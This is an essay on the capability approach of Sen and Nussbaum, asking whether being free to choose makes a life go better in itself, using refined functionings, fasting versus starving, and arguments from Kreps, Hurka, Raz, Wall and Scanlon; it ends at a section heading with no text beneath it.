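# The Capability Approach and the Value of Choosing for Oneself

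## Functionings, capabilities and two ways choice could matter

The capability approach is a framework for assessing how well people live by what they are able to do and be. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, introduced it in 1979, and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later developed her own version. Outside philosophy, it is best known from development work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, the United Nations Development Programme uses it as a broader alternative to measuring progress by national income per head. Its supporters share a core idea but disagree about much else. In their survey *The capability approach*, Robeyns and Byskov (2025) still list what kind of framework it is and how to define its core concepts among the open questions.

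Sen holds that being free to choose among different ways of living is part of what makes a life go well. If he is right, two people who end up in the same state may not be equally well off if one had alternatives and the other had none. Economists have mostly assumed that they would be.

### The basic terms

A functioning is something a person actually does or is. Robeyns (2014), in *Functionings and capabilities*, gives travelling, voting and caring for a child as examples of doings, and being well nourished, being illiterate and being depressed as examples of beings. Some functionings are bad for the person who has them. Other writers use the word only for things worth valuing, but Robeyns objects that this decides in advance what a theory of the good life is supposed to work out.

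A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, which takes more than legal permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has the right to vote but lacks the capability, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no means of getting there. Her neighbour with a car, who could vote but stays at home, has the capability without the functioning.

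Opportunities also have to be considered together. Take a poor single parent who could accept a job with long hours and a long commute, and so feed the family, or could stay at home and look after the children properly. Each is open to her and the combination is not, so a list of her opportunities one by one would make her look freer than she is. For this reason the basic object in Sen's account is the capability set: all the combinations of functionings that a person could really achieve, of which she realises one. (In his early writings "capability", in the singular, means this whole set. Nussbaum and most later authors speak of "capabilities" in the plural, one for each opportunity.)

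In *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, Sen (1983) uses his stock example, a bicycle, to distinguish a commodity, its characteristics, the capability it gives a person, and the pleasure that may result. The bicycle is a commodity with the characteristic of transportation, which it shares with buses and horses. It gives its owner the capability to move about in a way she otherwise could not, and moving about may give her pleasure. Sen identifies the standard of living with the capability to move, rather than with ownership or pleasure. An owner whose disability prevents her from riding gets no mobility from the bicycle, and a cheerful person may be happy without being able to move about at all.

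Conversion factors determine how far a person can turn a good into a functioning. For a bicycle, some are personal, such as her physical condition and whether she has learned to ride. Others are social, such as whether custom allows women to cycle, or environmental, such as whether there is a decent road. Two people with identical bicycles can therefore have very different capability sets, and a government might enlarge someone's set by building a road, without giving her any goods.

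### Why Sen rejected income, primary goods and satisfaction

The case against income starts from these differences in conversion. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, imagines two poor people. One has a higher income and eats more, but is more undernourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen thinks it obvious that this person does not have the higher standard of living. A country can likewise have a higher average income but a lower life expectancy. In World Bank figures for 1984 that Sen (1987) cites in *Freedom of Choice*, South Africa had a national product of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, compared with $360 and 70 years in Sri Lanka and $310 and 69 years in China. South Africa was then under apartheid, so part of this mismatch must reflect how unequally people shared income rather than how well they converted it, but average income was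 still a poor guide to how long people lived.

Social custom also affects which goods a person needs. Adam Smith observed in the eighteenth century that an English labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes, although people in other places and earlier times had gone without them and felt no shame. Sen uses this example to suggest a way to settle the old dispute over whether poverty is absolute or relative. Appearing in public without shame is the same functioning everywhere, but the goods needed to achieve it become more expensive as the surrounding society grows richer.

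Primary goods are a broader measure of advantage than income. The philosopher John Rawls used the term for things that every rational person presumably wants, whatever else she wants: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Measuring advantage this way leaves people to decide what to do with their share. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) argued that this approach has an element of "fetishism", because Rawls focused on goods rather than on what they do for people. Under Rawls's scheme, a disabled person with the same primary goods as everyone else has no further claim, even if she spends much of her income on getting around. Rawls had set such hard cases aside, arguing that they distract our moral perception. Sen replied that hard cases exist, and that needs also vary among ordinary people with their health, climate, work and body size.

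This is a good objection to using primary goods to measure how someone's life is going. It is less clearly an objection to using them to choose just institutions, as Rawls intended. Sen later granted that they might serve that purpose well enough.

The remaining measure is satisfaction, which utilitarians prefer. If the aim is the greatest total satisfaction, income should go to whoever turns it into pleasure most efficiently. In the 1979 lecture, Sen compares a disabled person with a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much pleasure from any given income. The wizard would receive the larger share. Equalising satisfaction avoids that result, but only while the disabled person is unhappy. If a sunny temperament, or a faith that reconciles him to his lot, makes him as satisfied as anyone, he loses his claim to help with moving about, even though he still cannot move about. Sen concludes that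 the claim must have rested on something other than the person's feelings, though Sen still counts being happy as one of several valuable functionings.

The contented disabled man may simply be lucky in his character. Many people are content for a worse reason, because they can expect little and have learned to want little. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. In a passage of *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen describes beggars, landless labourers, overworked servants and subjugated housewives who have come to terms with their situation, so that their deprivation hardly shows in their desires or feelings. Sen answers the objection that it is paternalistic to overrule someone's own satisfaction by distinguishing being satisfied from judging that one's life is good. He argues that a person can sensibly say she still values something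 she has learned to be happy without. But someone who has adapted thoroughly may have stopped valuing it as well. People who have never had a choice may likewise not miss it, so their contentment would be weak evidence that they lack nothing.

These objections do not yet show that choice matters, because a record of functionings alone would answer all of them. An assessor who noted that the man with the parasite is undernourished, or that the housewife is exhausted and ill, would have corrected the mistake without asking what else either of them could have done. Counting the alternatives they did not choose therefore needs a separate justification.

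Sen developed the capability approach in stages. In *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford University in May 1979, he spoke only of "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, meet one's nutritional needs and take part in the life of the community. He offered them as an answer to the question of what an egalitarian should want to equalise. Freedom became central in two works from 1985, the short book *Commodities and Capabilities* and his Dewey Lectures. In the lectures, printed that April in the *Journal of Philosophy* as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen (1985) separated two questions about a person that are easily confused. Nussbaum started from Aristotle and worked towards a fixed list of central capabilities that governments should guarantee up to a threshold. Sen has declined to draw up such a list and leaves the selection to public reasoning.

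### Well-being and agency, achievement and freedom

Sen's Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, distinguish a person's well-being from her agency. Her well-being is how well her own life goes for her. Her agency covers whatever goals she has reason to pursue, which can include things that do her no good. Sen argues that neither perspective can be reduced to the other.

Two motives for helping others illustrate Sen's distinction between well-being and agency. If another person's misery distresses me and I relieve it, I feel better too. Sen calls this "sympathy" and counts it as part of my own well-being. If I help even though I lose by it on balance, I act from "commitment", and what I achieve counts only towards my agency. People often choose from commitment, for the sake of their country or a relative, so Sen objects when economists infer a person's well-being from her choices.

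A further distinction, between achieving something and being free to achieve it, applies to well-being and to agency alike. Sen combined the two distinctions in an essay of 1993, in what Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* calls a four-fold grid. It can be filled in like this:

| | Achievement | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-being** | A woman is well nourished. | She has the food, money and health to be well nourished, whether or not she eats. |
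| **Agency** | A campaigner wins the fight for her cause, at the cost of her life. | A lawyer could give up a promising career to work for global justice, whether or not she does. |

The four can vary independently. What the campaigner achieves as an agent badly harms her well-being. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the lawyer who goes through with her plan gives up a steady income to work in dangerous places. She is worse off for it, but she may still be glad that she was free to go.

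For the value of choice, the grid matters because it separates two complaints that someone might make on losing her alternatives. She might say that she can no longer pursue what she cares about, or that nobody had the right to take the decision from her. Those are complaints about agency and about rights, and a person can accept both of them while denying that the loss makes her life go any worse for her. Sen's claim is bolder. He thinks that freedom can enter into well-being achievement itself, because choosing is one of the things people do, and a description of someone's life that leaves it out is incomplete. (His usual illustration is the difference between a person who fasts and a person who starves.)

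### Instrumental and intrinsic value

Choice has instrumental value when it leads to better results. For example, someone who picks her own dinner is more likely to get food she likes than someone who eats whatever she is served. Choice has intrinsic value if it is worth something to the person even when the result would have been the same without it. It can have both kinds of value, and almost nobody denies that it has instrumental value.

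Sen uses a case from consumer theory to isolate the disputed part, the intrinsic value of choice. A consumer's budget set contains all the bundles of goods she can afford. If the set shrinks until only the bundle she would have bought remains, standard economic theory treats her as exactly as well off as before, because economists value the set by the bundle she takes from it. Anyone who thinks she has lost something has to explain what she lost. She might have changed her mind tomorrow, or she might enjoy looking around, but these are effects of having options, so they count toward the instrumental value of choice. Its intrinsic value is whatever remains, if anything, after accounting for all such effects.

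Her freedom has clearly shrunk even if her purchase is the same, although economists sometimes argue that it cannot really have changed. Whether she is worse off as a result and whether society should care are separate questions. Sen insists on keeping all three apart, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to the others.

Market economists and socialists have each disagreed among themselves about whether freedom has intrinsic value. Among market economists, Milton Friedman defended freedom chiefly for what it produces, which he called its "fecundity", while James Buchanan thought that no general defence of democratic procedures could rest on their results. Among socialists, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner designed planned economies that included individual freedoms because they helped to allocate resources well, whereas Karl Marx treated people's control over the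 conditions of their own lives as one of the aims of socialism. According to the British economist John Hicks, whom Sen cites, even the classical economists of Adam Smith's tradition regarded efficiency as a secondary argument for economic freedom, and their successors largely forgot the primary one.

In ordinary life the question seldom has to be answered, because people mostly know their own needs better than anyone who might decide for them, and the instrumental argument is reason enough to let them choose. The question becomes pressing when someone else could reliably secure results at least as good. Suppose an AI gave a person every good functioning, including health and friendships, but left her nothing to choose. Would she be worse off than someone who lived the same life but could have lived a different one?

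## Refined functionings: why fasting differs from starving

Anyone who thinks that two people can live the same life but fare differently, because only one of them had alternatives, has to explain the difference. Sen answers that their lives were not quite the same. His 1987 lecture *Freedom of Choice* contrasts a person who starves involuntarily with a person who fasts. He had already given the details of the example in *The Standard of Living*, his contribution to the Tanner Lectures on Human Values. One person is starving because she is very poor, and the other because his religion, as he practises it, requires it. Sen stipulates that both are equally undernourished.

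A record of how well nourished people are would have the same entry for the man and the woman. But the man is fasting, and the woman cannot fast however little she eats, because fasting means going without food that one could have had. Sen calls a functioning "refined" when its description includes the alternatives the person had. Everyday language contains a few refined descriptions, such as "fasting".

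### Writing the alternatives into the description

Sen writes x/S for choosing x from the set S. Let x be going without food and y be eating normally. The religious man can do either, so his set S is {x, y}, and he achieves x/S. The poor woman's set T contains only x, and she achieves x/T.

Suppose a famine empties the shops, and the man's set shrinks from S to T. He goes without food as before, so he still takes x from the set. But his refined functioning has changed from x/S to x/T, which means he is now starving rather than fasting.

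The notation works for any kind of option, including the bundles of goods in a consumer's budget set. When her set shrinks to the one bundle she would have bought anyway, we compare x/S with x/T, which can have different values. Sen can still value a set by the item a person chooses from it, as economists habitually do, because the description of that item now includes the alternatives.

The notation leaves open whether x/S is worth more than x/T. Someone who thinks unchosen alternatives never matter can give both the same value, and someone who finds choice a burden can rank x/T higher. In the Tanner lectures, Sen imagines choosing lifestyle A when B, C and D are also available, then losing those three. He says only that it is "not absurd" to see some loss in his standard of living, and he gives special importance to the life a person actually leads. By 1987 he was firmer, and wrote that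 losing the chance to eat freely is a real loss even for someone who chooses to fast.

### Choosing as a functioning of its own

Sen also offers a second way to record the difference, in which choosing could be listed as a functioning of its own, next to being nourished and being sheltered. He cites Aristotle, who thought that the lower animals act voluntarily but do not choose. On this version, the man and the woman have the same entry for nourishment and different entries for choosing. Sen regards the difference between the two versions as largely a matter of formal representation. He cares that the description of a life includes freedom in one way or the other.

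Choosing is an odd item for such a list, however. *Functionings and Capabilities* (Basu and López-Calva, 2002) separates "basic" functionings from choosing, which it calls "supervenient" because it depends on the others. A number can represent how well nourished someone is, but representing her choosing takes the whole set of combinations of basic functionings from which she can choose. She also cannot normally adjust how much choice she has, because whether she eats more or less, she is picking from the same set. An evaluator therefore has to settle the basic functionings first and add choosing afterwards. Otherwise the definition would be circular, because the set that defines choosing would already include it.

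If the evaluator follows that order, the entry for choosing is S itself, and a person's full record is x together with S. Sen is therefore right that this version records the same information as x/S.

They can still give different results when someone assigns values to the entries, because one would naturally give a separate functioning its own value and add it to the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eating normally is worth 10, going without food is worth 2, and having both options adds 3. Then fasting is worth 5 and starving 2, while eating by choice is worth 13 and eating without an alternative is worth 10. Either man would lose 3 if he lost the alternative. But the man who was fasting would lose his fast, whereas the man who was eating would lose only the option of a fast he did not want. If fasting is instead worth 9 and eating by choice 11, their losses are 7 and 1, and no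 single value for choosing can produce both figures.

An evaluator who works with x/S can assign those values directly. One who treats choosing as a separate item can match them only by letting the value of choosing depend on what the person chose, and then it is hardly separate. Schokkaert, in *The capabilities approach*, mentions a version limited to one area of life, with a functioning such as exercising choice over what one eats. This separates the man who fasts from the woman who starves, but gives the man who fasts and the man who eats equal credit for choice. So Sen's claim holds for the information in the two versions, though not for every way of weighing it. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know how much nourishment or health it would be worth giving up for more choice. There may be a steady rate of exchange if choice is a separate ingredient, but not if its value depends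 on what a person does with it.

### What refinement does to consistent choice

Economists usually take rational choice to be consistent choice, and one of their most common tests of consistency is Property alpha, also known as the Chernoff condition or basic contraction consistency. If a person chooses x from a set of options, Property alpha requires her to choose x from any smaller set of those options that still includes x. For example, a diner who orders fish from a menu of fish, steak and pasta should still order fish after the kitchen runs out of steak. Partly because of this rule, economists can treat a person's choices as picking the best item from a fixed ranking.

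Sen's counterexample is about newspapers. A man prefers *The Times* to other papers and to reading no paper. The government then insists that people read only the "authentic" stories in *The Times*. He might now turn to another paper, or, if he cannot get one, he might stop reading newspapers. If he stops, he has gone from choosing *The Times* from the set S = {*The Times*, another paper, no paper} to choosing no paper from the set T = {*The Times*, no paper}. He has rejected *The Times* in a smaller set that still contains it, which violates Property alpha. His behaviour still makes sense, because reading a paper by preference is different from reading the only paper the government permits.

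Refining the options removes the violation. The larger set now contains *The Times*/S, another paper/S and no paper/S, and the smaller set contains *The Times*/T and no paper/T, so the two sets have no option in common. Property alpha applies only when the option chosen from the larger set also belongs to the smaller one. With refined options this never happens unless the two sets are identical, so the rule, in Sen's words, "demands nothing at all".

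This is a problem because the rule no longer excludes any pattern of choices. Suppose a diner orders fish when steak is on the menu and pasta when it is not, for no reason. The ordinary rule counts her as inconsistent. In refined terms, the two menus have no options in common, so her choices cannot conflict. A usable test would have to specify in advance which changes to a set of options alter the chosen item, presumably including the government's order but not the missing steak. Specifying them requires a view about why alternatives matter, which the notation does not provide.

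The newspaper example also shows less about well-being than the fasting example does. Sen uses it to make a point about predicting behavior, and it does show that people's preferences can depend on what else is on offer. But the reader who gives up newspapers may be protesting even though it leaves him worse off, since he now gets no news. In Sen's terms, that would be a matter of agency. The example would bear on well-being only if we added that *The Times* itself is worth less to the reader when he may read nothing else.

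### Why the capability set alone is not enough

Refining functionings corrects the mistake of looking only at achievements. In *Capabilities, Functionings and Refined Functionings* (2006), the economist Marc Fleurbaey used the idea against the opposite mistake of looking only at capabilities. Supporters of the capability approach often describe it as more comprehensive than a record of achievements because it takes account of freedom and contains at least as much information. Fleurbaey disputed the claim about information. A person's capability set includes the life she actually leads, but it does not identify which of the possible lives that is. An evaluator who knows only that a woman could have been healthy or ill does not know whether she is ill. Fleurbaey concluded that freedom and full information both favour refined functionings, by which he meant the pair of what a person achieves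 and what she could have achieved.

A third person makes this clear in the fasting example:

| | Could do | Does |
|---|---|---|
| **Religious man** | Eat or go without | Goes without |
| **Poor woman** | Go without | Goes without |
| **Well-fed neighbour** | Eat or go without | Eats |

An evaluator who looks only at achievements cannot distinguish the religious man from the poor woman. One who looks only at capability sets can, and *entitlements and capabilities* (2021) notes that considering the ability to be nourished is enough to distinguish fasting from starving. But that evaluator cannot distinguish the religious man from his neighbour, although only one of them is undernourished. An evaluator who considers both achievements and capability sets can distinguish all three people.

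The omission is more troubling when a life the person didn't choose was plainly better. Suppose two sisters, Anna and Beth, have the same capability set of three possible lives, scored out of ten for health and companionship: (8, 8), (5, 6) and (3, 4). Anna ends up with (8, 8) and Beth with (3, 4). An evaluator who considers only their sets must call them equally well off. Schokkaert, who explains Fleurbaey's argument with a case of the same form, thinks this judgement is defensible only if one judges people purely by their starting point and holds them fully responsible for their choices.

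A cousin, Clara, could have had only (5, 6) or (3, 4), and she took (5, 6). Beth had both of those options and a better one, so she ranks higher when their sets are compared, but Clara has more health and more companionship. The pair shows an evaluator both the better chances Beth had and the worse life she leads, though it does not settle which of them is better off overall.

How much this matters depends on why Beth ended up where she did. She may have chosen to spend years nursing a parent, out of what Sen calls commitment, but she is still ill and lonely, and an account of her well-being should include that. Or she may have made one bad decision when she was young. Schokkaert points out that such decisions shape people's options in old age, and asks how long people should remain responsible for them.

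Beth may also never have been able to bring herself to take the better options. For such cases, Schokkaert cites Sen's later argument that what counts is a person's actual ability to achieve something, so limits on her capacity to decide belong in the description of her set. Beth's set would then be smaller than Anna's, and the evaluator would no longer have to call them equal. This reply works for this explanation but not for the other two. It also tempts evaluators to infer from every bad outcome that the person could not have done better, in which case capability sets would only record what people achieved.

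Fleurbaey's argument is decisive against a pure capability approach, but Sen did not consistently hold that view. In the Tanner lectures, he thought it right "to a great extent" to concentrate on functionings when assessing the standard of living, and wanted to add capabilities to them. Basu and López-Calva agree that an evaluator needs both, "a set and a singleton". Their example is a man who stays in Poland instead of going to Florida. To assess his life, an evaluator has to know where he is and whether he could have gone, lacked the money or failed to get a visa.

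### Does the fasting example assume its conclusion?

A sceptic can object that refinement assumes what it is supposed to prove. Calling x/S and x/T different achievements does not show that the difference matters to the person, because any change in her circumstances can be included in the description of what she achieves. Eating breakfast while it rains in Peru differs from eating breakfast while it is dry there, but nobody is better or worse off for it. An economist who believes that the consumer with the shrunken budget set has lost nothing can accept Sen's notation and still believe this.

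Almost everyone would rather fast than starve, but this preference does not by itself show that choosing has intrinsic value, because the two people differ in more than their alternatives. The poor woman probably lacks many things besides food, and she may not know when she will next eat. The religious man can break his fast if he falls ill. That is a good reason to prefer his position, but the option to eat is valuable here as a means of protecting his health.

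The word "fasting" also implies a purpose. Suppose a man has a full larder but is too depressed to eat. In the terms of the example, he goes without food and could have eaten, so his record is x/S, the same as the religious man's. But he is not fasting, and few people would think him much better off than the woman who starves. So people must be responding to more than the alternatives when they compare fasting with starving.

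Fasting by definition involves turning something down, but most functionings do not. Someone who is asleep is just as much asleep whether or not she could have stayed up, and a cured patient is just as healthy if only one treatment was available. To cover these cases too, Sen's claim needs support other than the meaning of the word "fasting".

The sceptic's description is not neutral either, because recording only x, whatever else was available, assumes that the alternatives make no difference. Refinement removes that assumption without establishing that they do make a difference. I think this is all the notation can do, and the case for giving choice intrinsic value has to rest on separate reasons.

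### Does refinement make the capability set redundant?

If the description of every functioning already includes its alternatives, the capability set may seem redundant. Sen anticipated this point, noting that one can ask again which of these refined functionings are open to a person, but that the assessment already takes the alternatives into account.

The second round adds little in this example. The religious man's refined options are x/S and y/S. Both specify S, so anyone who knows one of them knows the whole set. Valuing x/S and then adding a value for the size of S would therefore count the same freedom twice. The objection is correct to that extent, but an evaluator still needs to know what S contains to write down x/S.

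Fleurbaey goes further. According to Schokkaert, he has argued that functionings can capture every relevant aspect of freedom. Speaking, travelling and taking part in politics are things people do. To judge whether people's freedom is real or only formal, an evaluator can look at the education, income and social relations they have achieved. To judge their freedom from avoidable disease, the evaluator can look at their health and access to care. The evaluator then doesn't have to list every life a person could have led. But Schokkaert points out that these indicators are indirect, and one has to understand how they combine with a person's surroundings to give her a choice. The idea is also looser than x/S, which requires the full set.

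### Which unchosen alternatives count?

Read literally, the notation implies that adding any option to a set changes the chosen item. If the religious man gains the option of hopping round his garden, his set is no longer S, so his achievement is no longer x/S, even though nobody would say that his fast had changed.

One response is to count only alternatives that are worth having. In a footnote to the Tanner lectures, Sen says that freedom depends on the quality of the alternatives as well as their number. If x is better than y and y is better than z, then the set {x, z} is better than {y, z}, and in an important sense {x} is better than {y}, even though neither {x} nor {y} offers any choice. This rules out measuring freedom only by the number of options, but it leaves open who decides what is better and how much a good unchosen option adds. Economists have tried to answer such questions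 with formal rankings of sets.

The relevance of the alternatives matters as well as their quality. A free concert ticket might be an excellent alternative, but only food would turn the poor woman's starvation into a fast. Which alternatives are relevant depends on the functioning, so an evaluator could not use even a complete ranking of sets by overall value to determine how to refine a particular achievement.

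Other people's choices create a further difficulty, which Schokkaert takes from Basu. Imagine an economy with only two people, who trade two goods at fixed prices. One can get more of a good only if the other gives some up, so whether a bundle she can afford is among the bundles open to her depends on what one assumes about him. In a market with many buyers, a single person's purchases hardly affect anyone else. The problem remains for functionings such as taking part in community life, which a person can achieve only if others take part too.

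Nobody can directly observe a life that a person did not lead. In *The evaluation of well-being in the functioning-capability space*, Tiraferri and Zoli (2005) propose to infer it from the lives of similar people. They group a population by characteristics such as age, sex or location, and treat what a group's members achieve as a guide to what each of them could have achieved. A person's refined functioning is then the value of her own achievement multiplied by a freedom factor, which rises with her group's achievements. If two women are equally healthy, the one whose group is healthier gets the higher score.

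Multiplying the value of a functioning by a freedom factor makes refinement measurable, but the freedom factor measures how well a person's peers are doing. If everyone in a group turns down the same option, as monks do with marriage, the option disappears from the data and the group looks less free than it is. Multiplication also fails to distinguish fasting from starving if going without food has a value of zero, because the product is then zero whatever the freedom factor.

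The alternative is to ask people what they could do. Schokkaert reports that one survey built for this purpose has more than 60 indicators across many areas of life, and that researchers have used it in national surveys in the United Kingdom and Argentina. He thinks researchers can manage the subjectivity of the answers, for instance by including data on personality. But people can report only the options they are aware of. A servant who has never imagined leaving her employer may not mention leaving as something she could do, even if she is free to go.

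## Does having a choice make a person better off in itself?

Describing a functioning together with its alternatives records what a person could have done instead, but it gives nobody a reason to care. Sen's case for caring starts with the consumer whose budget set shrinks to the one bundle she would have bought anyway. Step by step, the argument in Sen's *Freedom of Choice* goes like this:

1. The range of bundles a consumer can afford shows how free she is to choose among goods.
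2. When the other bundles disappear, that freedom shrinks, although her purchase stays the same.
3. Economists nevertheless count her as exactly as well off as before.
4. Freedom to choose is worth something to her in itself, because choosing is a valuable part of living.
5. She has therefore lost something that the economists leave out.

An economist can accept the rest of this argument without accepting that freedom to choose is valuable in itself. Sen states that claim as a condition: if freedom has intrinsic importance, then losing the alternatives reduces the person's advantage. The example can't establish that freedom has this importance, but it is useful for testing reasons to believe so. Anyone defending the claim has to identify a loss that remains when the consumer takes home the same goods, enjoys them just as much and would never have wanted the others.

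### Keeping options open

Economists do have an account of why people want options they may never use. Their usual method is the indirect utility rule, by which an option set is exactly as good as its best option:

V(S) = max u(x), where x ranges over the options in S and u(x) is the value of x.

In 1979 the American economist David Kreps considered people who pick a set of options now and one option from it later. For example, a diner might book a restaurant today and order tomorrow. Suppose she is equally likely to be in either of two moods when she orders. In the first, fish is worth 10 to her and steak 4. In the second, fish is worth 3 and steak 9. A restaurant that serves only fish or only steak is worth 6.5 to her on average. A restaurant that serves both is worth 9.5, because she can order fish in the first mood and steak in the second, so the flexibility is worth 3. If she already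 knew that she would be in the first mood, the fish restaurant would be worth 10 to her and adding steak would be worth nothing.

Kreps proved that uncertainty about future tastes can account for a wide range of behaviour. We can always describe someone as if she had this uncertainty, provided that her rankings of sets of options meet two conditions. She must never rank a set below a smaller set that it contains, and if adding certain options to a set gains her nothing, adding them to a larger version of that set must gain her nothing either. This makes it hard to show by observation that anyone values options for their own sake. A diner who valued them that way and ranked menus by the number of dishes would rank them exactly as if each dish were equally likely to be the only one she would want. Only a case that rules out uncertainty by assumption, as Sen's does, can separate the two explanations.

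The political philosopher Ian Carter seems at first to defend a stronger view. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview by Costella (2021), he argues that freedom is valuable as such, beyond the value of the particular things one is free to do. If only the worth of being able to worship, emigrate or change jobs mattered, we could discuss those freedoms one at a time and never need to ask how free someone is overall. Carter thinks we do have reason to ask, and that the answer should not depend on how good the options are.

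Carter calls this value "non-specific", and it is easy to mistake for intrinsic value. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he compares freedom to money, which people want without having any particular purchase in mind, even though money is only a means. His main reason for valuing freedom in the same way is that people don't know what they will want later, which extends Kreps's point from one dinner to a whole life. This is a strong practical reason not to take away people's options, since their wants do change, usually in ways they can't predict. But it doesn't apply to Sen's consumer, whose wants are fixed by stipulation. Carter also allows that freedom can be a component of some further good, such as autonomy, in which case the argument for freedom's value depends on the value of that good.

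Another explanation, which doesn't require choice to have intrinsic value, is that people enjoy choosing. They like browsing and feeling in charge. John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* describes a man who wakes up in a room with someone he has been longing to see. He gladly stays to talk, unaware that the door is locked. Locke used the case to show that a person can act voluntarily without being free. But the man also feels just as he would if he could leave, with the same pleasure of choosing, so a loss of that pleasure can't be the reason if the lock makes his evening worse for him. Many people will think that the lock makes no difference to how well his evening goes.

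### Choosing as part of a human life

Sen's own reason for valuing choice comes from Aristotle, who thought that choosing sets human beings apart from other animals, and that a creature does well by exercising its characteristic activities well. Together, these claims suggest that choosing belongs in any good human life. But some distinctively human activities, such as fraud, aren't good for anyone. Aristotle admired deliberating well about things that matter, which someone can do with two options as well as with twenty.

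John Stuart Mill gave two reasons to value choosing for oneself in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people exercise judgement, foresight and self-control only when they choose, and that these powers, like muscles, weaken without use. Choosing is therefore a means to choosing better later. Mill also granted that someone might follow a good path and avoid harm without ever choosing anything, but he asked what such a person would be worth as a human being, which suggests that choosing also matters in itself.

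In *Autonomy and Options*, the philosopher Wall quotes Mill's remark that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode". Wall notes that a quality can make a life more excellent without making it better for the person who lives it. Mill seems to be asking about excellence, so one could agree that a man who always follows guidance is less admirable than he might have been and still think he is as well off as anyone.

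In *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987), the philosopher Thomas Hurka compares someone who picks an action from ten possibilities with someone who has only that action available. Both do the same thing, but the first person also brings it about that she does not do the other nine, so more of what is true of her life is her own doing. Hurka thinks it is good in itself to be the cause of facts about one's life. If he is right, a person loses something when her budget set shrinks, even if she was never going to choose any of the options removed.

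It is hard to believe that every additional option makes a person better off in itself. A shopper who passes over a forty-first flavour of yoghurt has turned down one more thing, but that does not seem to do her any good. The claim is more plausible when the alternatives are important. A doctor who could have been a musician chose medicine over music, a decision that a doctor who never had access to an instrument did not get to make.

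Locke's room is a harder case for Hurka. The man stays because he wants to, and the lock has no bearing on why he stays. Hurka has to say that the man's not leaving is still not his own doing, and that this makes the evening worse for him. People who think the lock is harmless will reject at least one of these claims.

### Autonomy and the life one wants anyway

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz considered whole lives rather than single choices, and described autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. Autonomy, in his account, requires certain mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. He illustrated the need for adequate options with two people who lack them. A man who has fallen into a pit has enough food to survive, but he can make only trivial choices, such as whether to sleep now or later. A woman who shares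 a small island with a dangerous animal has only desperate choices, because she spends all her time trying not to be eaten.

Their lives are also miserable, which might be the whole reason nobody envies them. Wall therefore imagines someone who has hardly any significant options but is lucky enough to lead the kind of life he wants. Wall thinks this life is still deficient, because the person cannot shape it himself. Wall also imagines someone who weighs several options and takes the best, then learns that the others were never available. This person judges that his choice lacked something.

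The person in this last case may only be worried that he might want one of the other options next time. If he never discovers his mistake, he is in the same position as the man in Locke's room. Wall has made the disagreement clearer, but someone who thought the lock did no harm has no new reason to change their mind.

Wall draws on another idea, from Robert Nozick, that creates more difficulty for the economists. Sen's example assumes that the consumer has a best bundle, or at least one that she would have chosen. But some good lives can't be ranked against each other. Working as a nurse and playing the cello for a living may each be worthwhile in ways that can't be measured on a common scale. A person who chooses between them partly settles what her life will be about, and before she chooses, there may be no fact about which she would have picked. Then nobody can remove every option except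 the one she would have taken, because whoever removes the others has made the decision for her. This problem doesn't arise with groceries, but it does with the choices that people care about most.

Autonomy is a weaker reason to object to the loss of a single option. Wall and Raz both treat it as something people achieve over a life, or long stretches of one. A woman who chooses her work, friends and beliefs is still autonomous if one shop has only one bundle left. If autonomy requires only an adequate range of options, she can lose an option without becoming less autonomous, as long as the remaining range is adequate.

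Wall prefers to ask which range of options is best for a person, and he doesn't think the largest is always best. People also need to be able to close off options. He contrasts an ordinary marriage with the polygamous Mormon marriages that Mill discussed and believed women entered freely. Both kinds reduce a woman's later options, but Wall thinks only the polygamous kind leaves her with too little to decide.

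Raz limited the argument further, to modern societies. He thought people there need autonomy to prosper because so much, including jobs and marriages, depends on individual choice. Someone in a society that assigned jobs and spouses might do well with much less autonomy.

### What a choice can express

Choosing matters a great deal in some situations and hardly at all in others. In *The Significance of Choice*, lectures from 1986, T. M. Scanlon explains why by describing the different kinds of value choice can have. One kind is instrumental. When he orders for himself in a restaurant, he usually gets food he likes. This value depends on how well he knows the cuisine and who else could order. At an exotic restaurant with more sophisticated friends, he may get a better meal by letting them order.

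Scanlon wants to choose his wife's present himself, even though she would probably get something she liked better if she picked it. He wants it to come from him and to reflect his feelings and his memory of what she enjoys, which he calls "demonstrative" value. For the same reason, he wants to choose the pictures for his walls and write his own lectures, even if a talented graduate student could write better ones. He feels even more strongly about choosing his career and how he lives.

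Choice has "symbolic" value where people normally decide something for themselves unless they are incompetent. A diner may want to order his own meal, even if his friends would choose a better one, because he would publicly admit his ignorance by leaving it to them. This value depends on a society's expectations. Where parents normally arrange marriages, a woman who doesn't choose her own husband need not feel that anyone has judged her incapable.

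Unlike the value of flexibility, the demonstrative value of a choice can depend on having alternatives even when the object is the same and nobody's future wants are in question. Suppose a husband goes to buy his wife a present, and the shop has sold out of everything except the scarf he would have picked. She receives the same scarf, but it now reflects less of his taste and attention, and he may reasonably regret that even if she never finds out.

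However, Scanlon's example of choosing a present doesn't support the claim that having options is valuable in general. He values selecting the present himself, for this person and on this occasion, and the same concern can make a choice unwelcome. Scanlon says that if a friend and a stranger were competing for a job, he might prefer that someone else decide, because he wouldn't want the result to reflect how he weighed loyalty against merit. People also disagree about the value of particular choices. Some motorists resent a seat-belt law as a real loss of freedom, whereas Scanlon regards the loss as trivial.

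### Forced functionings and endorsement

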